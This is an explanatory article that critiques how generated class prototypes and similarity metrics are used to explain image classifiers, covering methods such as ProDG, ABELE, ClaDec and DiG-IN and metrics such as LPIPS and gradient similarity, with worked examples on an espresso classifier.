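Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion, start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The class name is an easy starting prompt, but the resulting picture may score well before the classifier has influenced it.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photograph of" various ImageNet classes and ran two classifiers on the images, one of them trained to resist adversarial examples. Both mostly gave the right label with high confidence. A high score is therefore weak evidence of where a realistic prototype came from. If the first image of an espresso already gets a probability of 98%, optimisation can add at most two percentage points, and most of the image may stay as first generated.

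*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the classifier's contribution easier to inspect by optimising readable words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier's response determines how the blanks should change. A builder can then read the final words. In preliminary experiments, however, the gradient that reached the text was so small that learning slowed or failed, so the method needed a second objective that favours the words with the best scores so far. The classifier's influence can evidently become very weak as it passes back through a generator.

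### How ProDG makes its pictures

ProDG, the 2026 method that illustrates parts of a network's last feature layer, uses a generator called FLUX.1-schnell. At each position in the image, this layer produces a list of numbers, one per channel. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, and a single visual feature is often spread over several channels. ProDG tries to separate them by multiplying each list by a matrix U:

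Z = UΦ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the layer's original output for image x. U is orthogonal, which means that it rotates the list without changing its length. To find a good rotation, Borycki and colleagues measure purity, the extent to which one channel dominates at the position where it is strongest:

purity(x; U, c) = Z_{c,h,w} / ‖Z_{:,h,w}‖

The numerator is the value of channel c at position (h, w), and the denominator is the length of the whole list of channel values there. If three channels have the values 1, 2 and 2, the length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the second channel's purity is 2/3. Its purity is 1 if the values are 0, 3 and 0, and also if they are 0, 0.03 and 0. Purity does not depend on how strong the activation is, so an image can have a purity of 1 for a channel that it barely activates.

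The procedure runs as follows:

1. FLUX draws pictures from the names of the classifier's classes. Each channel takes as its starting prompt the class name whose pictures are purest for it.
2. For the first 1,500 steps, the optimisation adjusts only U, to make the generated pictures purer.
3. It then alternates between adjusting U and adjusting the prompts' embeddings, the numbers that represent the text inside FLUX. The prompts are rewarded for purity, and penalised for moving far from the starting class name and for producing near-identical pictures.
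4. To explain a photograph, ProDG multiplies each channel's average activation, with negative averages set to zero, by the weight connecting that channel to the predicted class. It shows generated pictures for the channels with the highest results and draws a box around the part of each picture that activates the channel.

The last step uses the photograph and the classifier's real weights, so the choice of channels reflects the individual decision. It is less clear where the content of the pictures comes from. If a channel responds to brown foam and its purest class name is "espresso", FLUX starts with a typical espresso, and the penalty keeps the prompt close to that starting point. When Borycki and colleagues removed this penalty, the pictures became less coherent, so some of their coherence evidently comes from the class names. Removing the purity objective also made the pictures drift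 away from the intended concept, which suggests that the classifier contributes something too. Neither experiment shows which parts of a given picture come from the class name and which come from the classifier.

Treating only the boxes as the explanation can avoid some of this. If a box surrounds the foam, the viewer knows to disregard the handle. But the box marks where the channel responds in a synthetic picture, and the channel could respond to something else in photographs.

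### What the unchanged logits prove

ProDG keeps every logit the same by multiplying the final weights W by the transpose of U, which undoes the rotation. For a list of average activations v, the logits are:

(WUᵀ)(Uv) = Wv

For example, suppose two channels have average activations of 1 and 3, and their weights for "espresso" are −1 and 2. The channels contribute −1 and 6, so the logit is 5. Rotating by 45 degrees changes the activations to about 2.83 and 1.41, and the weights to about 0.71 and 2.12. The contributions become 2 and 3, and the logit is still 5. The first channel counted against "espresso" before the rotation, but both channels support it afterward.

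Any rotation, even a random one, preserves the logits in this way. Borycki and colleagues report identical accuracies for the original and rotated networks, such as 80.8% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These results confirm the algebra and rule out programming errors, but they are not evidence that this rotation divides the evidence into meaningful parts or that FLUX has drawn those parts correctly. Because the optimisation selects U by its purity on generated pictures, the generator also influences which parts are chosen, as well as how they are illustrated.

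The paper's claim of "absolute faithfulness" therefore covers only the predictions. Real photographs could help show whether the pictures are faithful too. ProDG's predecessor, *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), introduced the purity score and the reversible matrix, but illustrated each channel with the five training photographs that activated it most. Someone with access to photographs could run the same search on ProDG's rotated channels. If a channel's generated pictures showed coffee foam but the photographs that activated it most showed tree bark, the generated pictures would be misleading. The published comparison of ProDG and EPIC relies instead on example pictures and people's preferences.

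Borycki and colleagues acknowledge a limitation they call generative prior bias. If a concept lies entirely outside what the generator has learned, the optimisation may struggle to produce a valid prototype, so specialised fields would need a specialised generator. The resulting pictures might at least look wrong, but errors with a more familiar concept could be harder to see, since FLUX could leave out a fine speckle in the foam just as a smoothing penalty can.

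### What the ProDG user study measured

In the ProDG user study, people saw a photograph and two sets of prototypes, one started from the names of strongly activated classes and the other from randomly selected classes, and chose the set that better matched the photograph. They chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, an older method that replaces the classifier's final part.

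These figures aren't comparable, because the EPIC study set a harder task. Its participants had to decide which of the classifier's two highest-scoring classes was its prediction. Telling an espresso from a cup of tea is harder than telling it from a randomly chosen class, such as a tractor. The ProDG paper's values for EPIC and InfoDisent match those in the EPIC paper, including the p-values, so they appear to come from the older EPIC study.

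The studies also differ in size. For EPIC, Borycki and colleagues collected answers from 60 people per dataset, with 20 questions each. The ProDG study used three ImageNet photographs and three of birds, and doesn't give the number of participants. With only three photographs, average accuracy depends heavily on which ones are chosen. If everybody got one right and guessed on the other two, the average would already be 67%. Accuracy was lower on the birds, where the classes look alike.

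Even a large version of this study would mostly measure whether participants can match pictures that look alike. A participant who sees a tortoise beside generated images of tortoises and buses can choose correctly without learning anything about the classifier. Starting the prompts from class names makes the choice easier, because the images may show the right class before any optimisation. The result shows that ProDG's pictures retain information about the class, which is fairly easy to achieve.

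In a harder test in the EPIC study, people judged from the explanation whether the classifier was right. On ImageNet they recognised 64% of its correct predictions but only 45% of its mistakes. On birds they caught 29% of the mistakes. Real photographs that strongly activate the right channels can therefore still lead people to accept a wrong answer, and smoother generated images seem unlikely to do better.

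### Labelling the generated pictures with the classifier

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that uses the classifier more directly. ABELE generates many images similar to the input photograph and has the classifier label each one. Its explanation therefore depends on the input, unlike a fixed class prototype.

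ABELE's generator is an adversarial autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called a code, a decoder rebuilds the image from the code, and a third network, the discriminator, rejects codes unlike those of real data. ABELE varies the code of the photograph being explained, decodes the variations the discriminator accepts, and records the label the classifier gives each resulting image. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the code, to predict those labels. ABELE uses the tree's rules to find codes that should produce exemplars, pictures with the same label as the photograph, and counter-exemplars, similar pictures with a different label.

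For a handwritten nine, some exemplars looked almost like a four but still had a closed loop at the top. One counter-exemplar had a gap in the loop, and the classifier labeled it a four. This comparison is more informative than a typical nine because it shows a change that goes with a different decision. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies ABELE to skin lesions, where it is harder for a viewer to tell which of several changes matters.

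Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as the share of generated pictures on which the tree and the classifier agree. They tested ABELE on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs against LIME, an established method that fits a simple model to altered copies of an image. ABELE had higher fidelity on all three image sets when the classifier was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), but LIME had slightly higher fidelity when it was a neural network. ABELE's scores varied less with both classifiers.

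A tree could have high fidelity and still miss the classifier's main reason for a label. Suppose a classifier recognises espresso by a speckle that the autoencoder can't reproduce. No decoded picture contains the speckle, so the classifier must label them all using something else, such as colour. A tree that has learned the colour rule could agree with the classifier on every decoded picture and still be wrong about real photographs of espresso. This is a real risk with autoencoders as small as ABELE's, whose code for a colour photograph has only 16 numbers. The typical error per pixel on test photographs was about 45 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a fine speckle would probably be lost.

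### Separating the decoder's errors from the classifier's

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, present ClaDec, a method that trains a decoder to rebuild a photograph from the activations the photograph produces in one layer of the classifier. Anything the layer has discarded should be missing or wrong in the result. But the decoder also makes errors of its own, which viewers could mistake for properties of the classifier, so Schneider and Vlachos add a reference picture to deal with this problem.

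Schneider and Vlachos train a second network, the reference, with the same design but only to reproduce images. Viewers see the original image and two reconstructions, one from the classifier's activations and one from the reference network. If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may have lost it. If it is missing only from the classifier's reconstruction, the classifier probably discarded it. For pictures of handbags, both reconstructions lost the fine texture, so that loss isn't evidence about the classifier. Only the reference reconstruction kept the shades of grey, which suggests that the classifier made little use of them.

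The reference is less helpful with details that the decoder adds. A decoder trained to minimise its average error will fill gaps with whatever is typical. If the activations indicate an espresso but contain nothing about the cup, the decoder will probably produce a cup with a handle. The reference network's code records whether there was a handle. If there wasn't, the handle would appear only in the classifier's reconstruction, and the comparison would wrongly attribute it to the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, a palm tree on a white beach turned into a palm tree on greenery. The missing sand is evidence about the classifier, but the decoder may have added the greenery.

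To test whether the reconstructions contain what matters for classification, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, reconstructions from the second-to-last stage of a ResNet gave 60.2% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for the reference images, even though the reconstructions were less accurate copies. At the last layer, which produces the class scores, the reconstructions did worse than the reference images, with 38.9% accuracy compared with 50.8%.

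They also measured the tradeoff between readability and accuracy. A setting called α controls how much weight the decoder's training gives to producing the right class rather than a close copy. At α = 0, the reconstructions were recognisable, and a new classifier trained on them reached 88.2% accuracy. At α = 0.9, the copies were only slightly worse, and accuracy rose to 90.1%. At α = 1, where copying carried no weight, accuracy was 90.3%, but people couldn't recognise the pictures. A builder can therefore get most of the accuracy gain while losing little readability. This is encouraging, but the objective favours images that work well for a classifier, and that doesn't guarantee that the same features work in photographs.

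Their most useful experiment for judging generated prototypes used a classifier with random settings. They decoded its activations, then repeated the process after different amounts of training:

| Rounds of training | Classifier's accuracy | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of a new classifier trained on the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.4 | 85.0% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 6.4 | 88.0% |
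| 4 | 88.5% | 6.6 | 89.3% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 6.2 | 89.6% |
| 64 | 90.4% | 6.1 | 89.5% |

The untrained classifier did no better than chance, but its activations produced the most accurate reconstructions. Layers with random weights preserve much of the information in an image, and a trained decoder can recover it. A recognisable picture is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Training the classifier made the reconstructions more useful for classification, but only by about 4.5 percentage points.

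### A convincing class image with no classifier

In the extreme case, a prototype has no connection to any classifier. Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, developed a way to show what an image generator represents as typical. They start with 1,000 samples of random noise and average the activations of one of the generator's middle layers. They adjust each sample to bring its activations closer to the average, remove a little noise, and repeat this for roughly the first half of the denoising process. The samples converge on nearly the same sharp picture, a "mental average" of the prompt, whereas averaging the pixels of 1,000 generated dogs would give a brown blur.

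These pictures do well on the qualities people tend to look for in a prototype. Across 12 concepts, the average distance between pictures from different starting points was 0.03, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for two adapted methods that also produced realistic images. These pictures also got the highest score from a model trained on human preferences. The result for "astronaut" was a centred figure in a detailed suit, and "freedom" consistently produced the Statue of Liberty.

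An "espresso" made this way would be sharp, typical and repeatable. Most ImageNet classifiers would probably label it correctly, judging by how classifiers responded to the plain Stable Diffusion images in *DiG-IN*. It might even pass a path-similarity check, which favours images close to the class average, although nobody seems to have tried this. Someone could present the same picture as the prototype for ten different classifiers, and viewers would find it equally convincing each time.

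The picture depends on the generator. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues made an average "soldier" with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Two produced a man, a version for pixel art produced a more gender-neutral figure, and one for flat animation produced a female cadet. If these had been prototypes for a classifier, a viewer might have concluded from the first two that the classifier associated soldiers with men, when the association came from the generator. Changing the generator doesn't always reveal the problem. All four versions drew "Italy" as a canal in Venice, so related generators may agree only because they share a bias.

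Pictures and decisions can separate even when one model produces both. A generative classifier learns how likely an image x would be under each class y, written p(x | y), and chooses the class that makes the image most likely. It can also draw samples of each class. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how to change the samples without changing the decisions, by mixing in a second source of images:

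p̃(x | y) = λp(x | y) + (1 − λ)p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every class, so it can't change which class comes out highest if the classes are equally common. With λ = 0.01, the classifier makes the same decisions as before, but 99% of its samples come from the other source, which could consist entirely of bicycle pictures. The paper nevertheless treats a feature that appears in the samples as sufficient evidence that the classifier uses it. Its own construction seems to contradict this, because the bicycles appear in the samples but don't affect the decisions.

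### Changing the classifier and keeping the generator

These cases suggest a control, which any builder can run by remaking the prototypes with a different classifier but the same generator, starting prompt and settings. Features that remain when the classifier changes probably come from the generator.

The simplest replacement is a classifier with random settings. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied this test to heat-maps and found that people judging explanations by eye can favour methods whose pictures look compelling but are insensitive to the model. For prototypes, a builder could make 20 pictures of "espresso" with the trained classifier and 20 with the randomised one, then count how many in each set show a handle. If 18 of the first set and 17 of the second do, the viewer learns nothing about the trained classifier from the handle. The builder needs several pictures from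 each classifier because two runs with the same classifier also differ.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only a network's upper layers leaves some of its activations largely unchanged, so an explanation may legitimately stay similar. Randomising every layer avoids this. The paper also points out that explanations containing random noise can do well on randomisation tests, since noise changes every time. ProDG uses the classifier to assign class names to channels. A randomised classifier would assign different names, and this alone might change the pictures from tortoises to buses, so the names have to stay fixed for the test to show what the optimisation adds.

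Comparison with a randomised classifier is a weak test, however. The trained classifier's prototypes could differ from the randomised one's because the trained classifier recognises coffee, even if the handle comes from the generator. For a more specific test, the builder could retrain the network on photographs in which handles are equally common in every class, so that a handle no longer helps to identify an espresso. If handles then disappear from most of the prototypes, the original classifier was probably responsible for them. If they remain, either the generator is adding them or the retrained classifier still relies on handles, which the builder can check by covering the handles in real photographs.

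An arbitrary second classifier is less informative, because two classifiers that use the same features should produce the same pictures. ClaDec's reconstructions of the beach photograph are promising because they differed between a VGG network and a ResNet, in the ground and in the shape of the treetop, although the reference images for the two networks were similar. ProDG's published experiments report the accuracy and the variety of the pictures for each of several classifiers, but they don't report whether the pictures change from one classifier to another.

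Augustin and colleagues build the comparison into the optimisation. They look for a picture that one classifier, f, assigns to a class and another, g, does not:

max [p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)]

A handle that raises both probabilities equally doesn't change the difference between them. The generator may still draw one by default, but the starting picture will usually have one too, so the viewer can compare the two pictures to see what changed. When *DiG-IN* compared CLIP with a standard ImageNet classifier, the picture for "waffle iron" became a plate of waffles, and the one for "wooden spoon" became a spoon on a wooden table. CLIP had apparently matched parts of the class names.

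They also compared four neurons that all seemed to respond to water. Each neuron's picture showed a particular kind of water and didn't strongly activate the other three. Prototypes for two classifiers can be tested the same way, by showing each classifier the pictures made for the other. If both give all the pictures the same scores, the differences between the pictures don't matter to either classifier.

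A faithful prototype must change when the classifier changes, but the change could still be a pattern that matters only in synthetic images. *DiG-IN* therefore also searched for real images. CLIP made the same errors on photographs of waffles, stone arch bridges and spoons on wooden tables as it had on the generated images. It also labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

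## How the nearest real image is chosen and what it adds

Augustin and colleagues checked their generated images by finding real photographs on which the classifier made the same errors. The builder of a paired explanation chooses the photograph only for its resemblance to the prototype, so it is not the same kind of check, although it looks like one. The second premise therefore depends on the similarity metric. The common metrics measure quite different things, and most use no information about the classifier.

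### Comparing pixels

The simplest metric subtracts one image from the other. If x and y are the two lists of 150,528 numbers, the squared pixel distance is

d(x, y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the nearest image is the one with the smallest total. Every pixel counts equally, so large areas dominate. Suppose the handle of a cup fills 2% of the prototype and the tabletop fills 60%. A photograph without the handle might differ from the prototype by 0.5 in that area, which adds 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 to the average squared difference. A tabletop that is darker by 0.2 adds 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024. The darker table therefore counts almost five times as much as the missing handle. Moving the cup a few centimetres to the left could matter more than either.

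Pixel distance is also largely insensitive to blur. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. If a classifier relies on a fine speckle in the foam, the nearest photograph by pixel distance could easily have no speckle.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

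SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's average value, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows. SSIM penalizes a slightly darker tabletop less than pixel distance does, but the details still have to be in the same places. The pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but their covariance is −0.25, so the score is almost −1, the lowest possible. A person would see the same fine stripes in both. Two cups of speckled foam could get a poor score for the same reason.

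### Metrics fitted to human judgement

Zhang and colleagues designed a metric to agree better with people. Their Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

For each position p in layer l, aₗₚ and bₗₚ are vectors of the two images' channel activations, each scaled to unit length. The metric multiplies the differences between these vectors by the channel weights wₗ, sums the squares, averages the sums over the layer's Nₗ positions, and adds the averages across layers. A lower result means a closer match. The scaling discards the overall strength of the activations at each position, and the metric compares each position in one image with the same position in the other.

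The weights are fitted to 484,000 human judgements collected by Zhang and colleagues. Most came from a task in which participants saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Guessing would agree with the participants' choices 50% of the time, and a person agreed with the others 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel distance scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. The activations of three standard classifiers, before any fitting, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%.

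This is good evidence that LPIPS measures distortion roughly as people do. But a paired explanation has to choose between photographs of different cups on different tables. Zhang and colleagues kept their patches to 64 by 64 pixels partly to limit the influence of what the pictures showed. They also ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, a question with no general answer. For a classifier, the answer depends on whether it uses shape or colour, and we can't learn that from judgements about distorted patches.

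Other researchers have nevertheless used LPIPS to compare whole photographs. The classifier in *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) stores 2,000 training images and explains each decision by showing the three that contributed most. Kim and Ha estimate how similar a person would find these images to the input using LPIPS and DISTS, a related metric that penalizes misaligned texture details less. They call both imperfect proxies and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Their network had the lowest distances on all five image collections tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its top image had an average LPIPS distance of 0.54 from the input, compared with 0.62 for the best of four competing methods.

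Other figures in the same paper suggest that resemblance is little guide to how the classifier works. On photographs of birds, two of the rivals had nearly equal LPIPS distances, 0.679 and 0.682, although one identified 22% of the birds correctly and the other 74%. When Kim and Ha raised the number of stored images from 200 to 5,000, the distance fell from 0.575 to 0.534 while accuracy stayed at about 96.7%. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close match, so a builder could make a paired explanation look better by storing more images, without learning anything more about the classifier.

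Better classifiers may not have features closer to human judgement. Among the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared, better classifiers tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.64). But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the relationship could be negative. If that holds for current classifiers, a metric fitted to human judgements may become a worse guide to classifiers as they improve.

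### Comparing embeddings

Most recent tools compare embeddings, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' magnitudes. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so it does not depend on the overall strength of the activations.

The embedding often comes from a general-purpose network. CLIP learned from images with captions, so its embedding mostly reflects what captions mention. A caption such as "a cup of espresso on a table" usually leaves out details like the speckle in the foam. DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, partly by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. Both can match a cup on the left of one photograph with a cup on the right of another, which pixel distance can't do. Neither embedding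 contains information about the classifier under study. If the builder switches to a different classifier, the prototype may change, but the search isn't adjusted to the features that the new classifier uses.

The obvious alternative is to measure distance in the classifier's own embedding, normally the activations of the last layer before the logits. Anything the classifier has discarded by that point can't affect the match. But all 1,000 classes share this layer, so much of what it encodes is irrelevant to any one class. A feature that helps distinguish breeds of cat counts towards the distance between two pictures of espresso, even if its weight for "espresso" is zero.

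### A worked example

Suppose that the embedding has only three features, for shape, colour and texture, and that the logit for "espresso" is

0.2 × shape + 0 × colour + 3 × texture

This classifier relies almost entirely on the texture of the foam. The builder has a prototype and two photographs to choose from:

| Image | Shape | Colour | Texture | Squared distance from the prototype | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
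| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Photograph A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Photograph B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 2.91 |

The distance is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.66 for A and 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.05² = 1.13 for B, so the screen shows A. Cosine similarity also favours A (0.90 against 0.82 for B). A viewer would see a brown disc in a round cup in both the prototype and photograph A, and would conclude that the classifier recognises espresso by its shape and colour. But A's logit is only about a quarter of the prototype's, while the logit of the rejected photograph, B, is nearly as high as the prototype's.

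The mistake comes from counting all three features equally. Multiplying each difference by the feature's weight before squaring it gives

d_w(g, r) = Σᵢ wᵢ² (gᵢ − rᵢ)²

The distance is now 5.76 for A and 0.04 for B, which reverses the choice. Both calculations used the classifier's own embedding, so using the right embedding isn't enough by itself.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works this way. A twin system pairs a neural network with a separate program that looks up similar past cases. Most methods that explain by example compare activations, but this one compares contributions, which are activations multiplied by their connection weights to the predicted class. It therefore tends to find cases that the network classified the same way as the input, and for similar reasons. Keane and colleagues report that it outperformed the older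 weighting methods in their field. Their search starts from the input, but it could start from a prototype instead.

Weighting by a single logit can still mislead, because the classifier's decision depends on how one logit compares with another. Suppose the logit for "cup" is 2 × shape + 3 × texture. Texture then raises both logits equally, and subtracting the "cup" logit from the "espresso" logit leaves −1.8 × shape. A search weighted by the "espresso" logit would still return B for its texture, although texture doesn't help separate espresso from cups. To avoid this, the builder would have to weight the features by the difference between the two logits, and would need another photograph for each rival class.

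The weights may also vary from image to image. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) distinguishes global weights, which are the same for all queries, from local weights, which are computed separately for each query. In the last layer, each class has a single fixed set of weights, but how much a feature in an earlier layer matters usually depends on what else is in the picture. In a paired explanation, even local weights would describe which features matter near the prototype, and different features might matter near the photograph the viewer wants explained.

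### A likeness nobody can see

Matching on what the classifier uses creates the opposite problem. Consider a third photograph, C, perhaps a close-up of grey concrete, with the values 0.1 for shape, 0 for colour and 1 for texture. Its weighted distance from the prototype is 0.03, so it is a closer match than B, and its logit is 3.02. C is an excellent match on the features the classifier uses, but the viewer sees a cup of coffee paired with concrete.

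If the viewer can see that the concrete and the foam have the same speckle, this may be the most informative pair, much like the case in *Feature Visualization* where a photograph of a spoon helped to show that a neuron responded to the texture of fur. But the speckle may be too fine to see, or it may be one of several thousand unnamed features. The viewer would then probably assume that the software had made a mistake, or invent a likeness, such as the grey of the saucer.

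This seems to happen in practice. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) discusses a twin system that multiplies activations by their weights, and cites a 2023 study by Ford and Keane in which non-experts had difficulty with this approach in less familiar domains, most clearly when the classifier was wrong, which is when an explanation matters most. The paper's own method selects examples that are typical of their class and interpretable to non-experts. This is sensible, but it has the same drawback as the regularisers used to clean up prototypes, because once readability influences the choice of photograph, some of the resemblance comes from the selection rule and not from the classifier.

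### Experiments that compare metrics

One tool shows class prototypes with near hits (similar images with the same label) and near misses (similar images with a different label). Its developers tested similarity metrics based on raw pixels, the embedding of the classifier being explained, and the embedding of VGG16, a general ImageNet classifier. They used handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST and 1,100 photographs of metal castings, some with defects.

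The classifier's own embedding did best on the digits. For a seven, it returned ones with something like a corner at the top, which could make a one pass for a seven. VGG16's embedding soon returned plain lines. The advantage was much less noticeable on the castings. The developers attribute this to the castings looking almost identical apart from their defects, so that a general embedding also picks up on the defects. If so, the choice of embedding matters less for uniformly photographed factory parts than for espresso, where cups, tables and lighting vary.

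The developers also tried three distance measures within each embedding. The measures returned the same image only about 30% of the time, although the differing images looked much alike. With the classifier's embedding, the near misses often stayed the same even when the input changed. The developers had no objective measure of similarity, so they judged random samples by eye. Their judgments show which images looked informative to people who already knew the task, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

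Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, replaced inspection with three tests. They used two collections of images, two of text and two of tabular data, and searched for the training example most similar to each test example:

1. In the model randomisation test, they ranked the training examples by similarity, first with the trained network and then with a randomised one. A metric passes if the two rankings are nearly unrelated.
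2. In the identical class test, the most similar example should have the class that the network predicted.
3. In the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained the network to tell those two apart. The most similar example should still belong to the same original class.

The first is a minimum requirement for faithfulness, and the other two are minimum requirements for plausibility. The table gives average success rates for seven of the fourteen metrics.

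| Metric | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Squared distance, last layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
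| Cosine, gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Metrics that use only the raw input fail the first test because their rankings can't change with the network. General embeddings such as CLIP and DINOv2 would fail it for the same reason. The all-layer metrics failed because their rankings with the trained and randomised networks correlated above 0.7 on some collections. This fits Schneider and Vlachos's finding that an untrained network preserves much of the information in an image.

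Matching on the last layer finds an image of the right class far more often than matching on the raw input, but it is no better at finding the right subclass. If the random merging puts cats and lorries in the same class, the image chosen to explain a cat may be a lorry. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their networks distinguished the subclasses, so the information existed somewhere in the network. These are averages over very different kinds of data, and the results varied widely. Still, they suggest that the embedding closest to the decision is also likely to produce matches that make no sense to a viewer.

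Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last metric in the table. It uses gradients, which here measure how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect its error on an example. Two examples are similar if they would push the parameters in the same direction. For a simple linear classifier, the score is the product of two cosines:

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The first term compares the residuals, and the second compares the inputs. A residual is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "espresso" and "cup". A prototype labelled "espresso" with probabilities of 88% and 12% has the residual (−0.12, 0.12). A photograph labelled "espresso" with probabilities of 70% and 30% has the residual (−0.3, 0.3), so the cosine between the residuals is 1. A photograph labelled "cup" with probabilities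 of 30% and 70% has the residual (0.3, −0.3), so the cosine is −1. Photographs of cups therefore score below every photograph of espresso, whatever they look like.

The metric's result on the identical class test is near-perfect partly because the metric uses the labels. Hanawa and colleagues found that the first term was also essential in deep networks. That term did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the metric's lead there must come from the rest of the gradient. That lead is more meaningful, but it only shows that the matches make more sense to people.

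The dot product, a · b, failed because it doesn't divide by the lengths of the two vectors, so an example with very strong activations can get the highest score for almost any query. Hanawa and colleagues found that metrics of this kind kept selecting the same few extreme images, regardless of class. Squared distance can also favor extreme images when the query is itself extreme. Suppose an extreme prototype has the embedding (10, 0), and two photographs have (1, 0) and (3, 3). The first photograph points in the same direction as the prototype, but its squared distance is 81, while the second's is 58, so squared distance would select the second. Cosine similarity would select the first, which scores 1 against the second's 0.71.

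Real photographs rarely cause this problem, but prototypes made by activation maximisation often activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. Cosine similarity is therefore safer for them. Neither comparison used generated prototypes as queries, so a metric that did well in these tests might do worse in a paired explanation.

### Explaining the similarity score

A builder who can't find an ideal metric could at least tell viewers what the match is based on. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, break a similarity score down by concept. They use a sparse autoencoder to write each embedding as a weighted sum of concepts, such as stripes or a type of neckline. They remove one concept from the first image's embedding and record how far the score falls, then do the same for the second image.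 The sum of the two falls is the concept's importance:

e_k(a, b) = [f(a, b) − f(a∖k, b)] + [f(a, b) − f(a, b∖k)]

Here f is the similarity metric and a∖k is the embedding a without concept k.

Photograph A from the worked example shows how this could help. With the dot product as the metric, its similarity to the prototype is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2. Removing shape from either embedding lowers the score by 0.9, so the importance of shape is 1.8. The importance of colour is also 1.8, and that of texture is 0.4. Shape and colour together account for 90% of the similarity, but they contribute only 0.18 of the photograph's logit of 0.78. A display with both sets of figures would show viewers that the obvious likeness contributes little to the classifier's output.

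Roberts and colleagues tested the method on general networks and photographs of clothing, and didn't compare the concepts with a classifier's weights. In one example, they explain why DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, gave a high score to a striped shirt and a striped blouse. Stripes were the most important concept, but the top five also included the contrast between the garment and its background. They found that such background concepts are prominent when a network hasn't been adapted to the subject. A search for the real image nearest to an espresso prototype could therefore partly match images by their tabletops.

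They also searched for other pairs of images that were similar for the same reason as a given pair. Choosing pairs with a similar cosine score often preserved the overall look but lost the reason, for example by returning plain shirts for striped ones. Choosing pairs by their pattern of concept importances recovered the stripes. The importances also predicted cosine scores, explaining 94% of their variation, compared with 73% for a method that blurs parts of the image. So the concept-based method seems to describe the metric accurately. It assumes that the effects of concepts add together, which Roberts and colleagues regard as a first approximation. They leave further user studies to future work.

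### Some photograph is always nearest

A search for the nearest real image always returns one, even if the prototype is a picture of static. Viewers would reasonably assume that the photograph is close to the prototype, but the nearest photograph may still be far from it.

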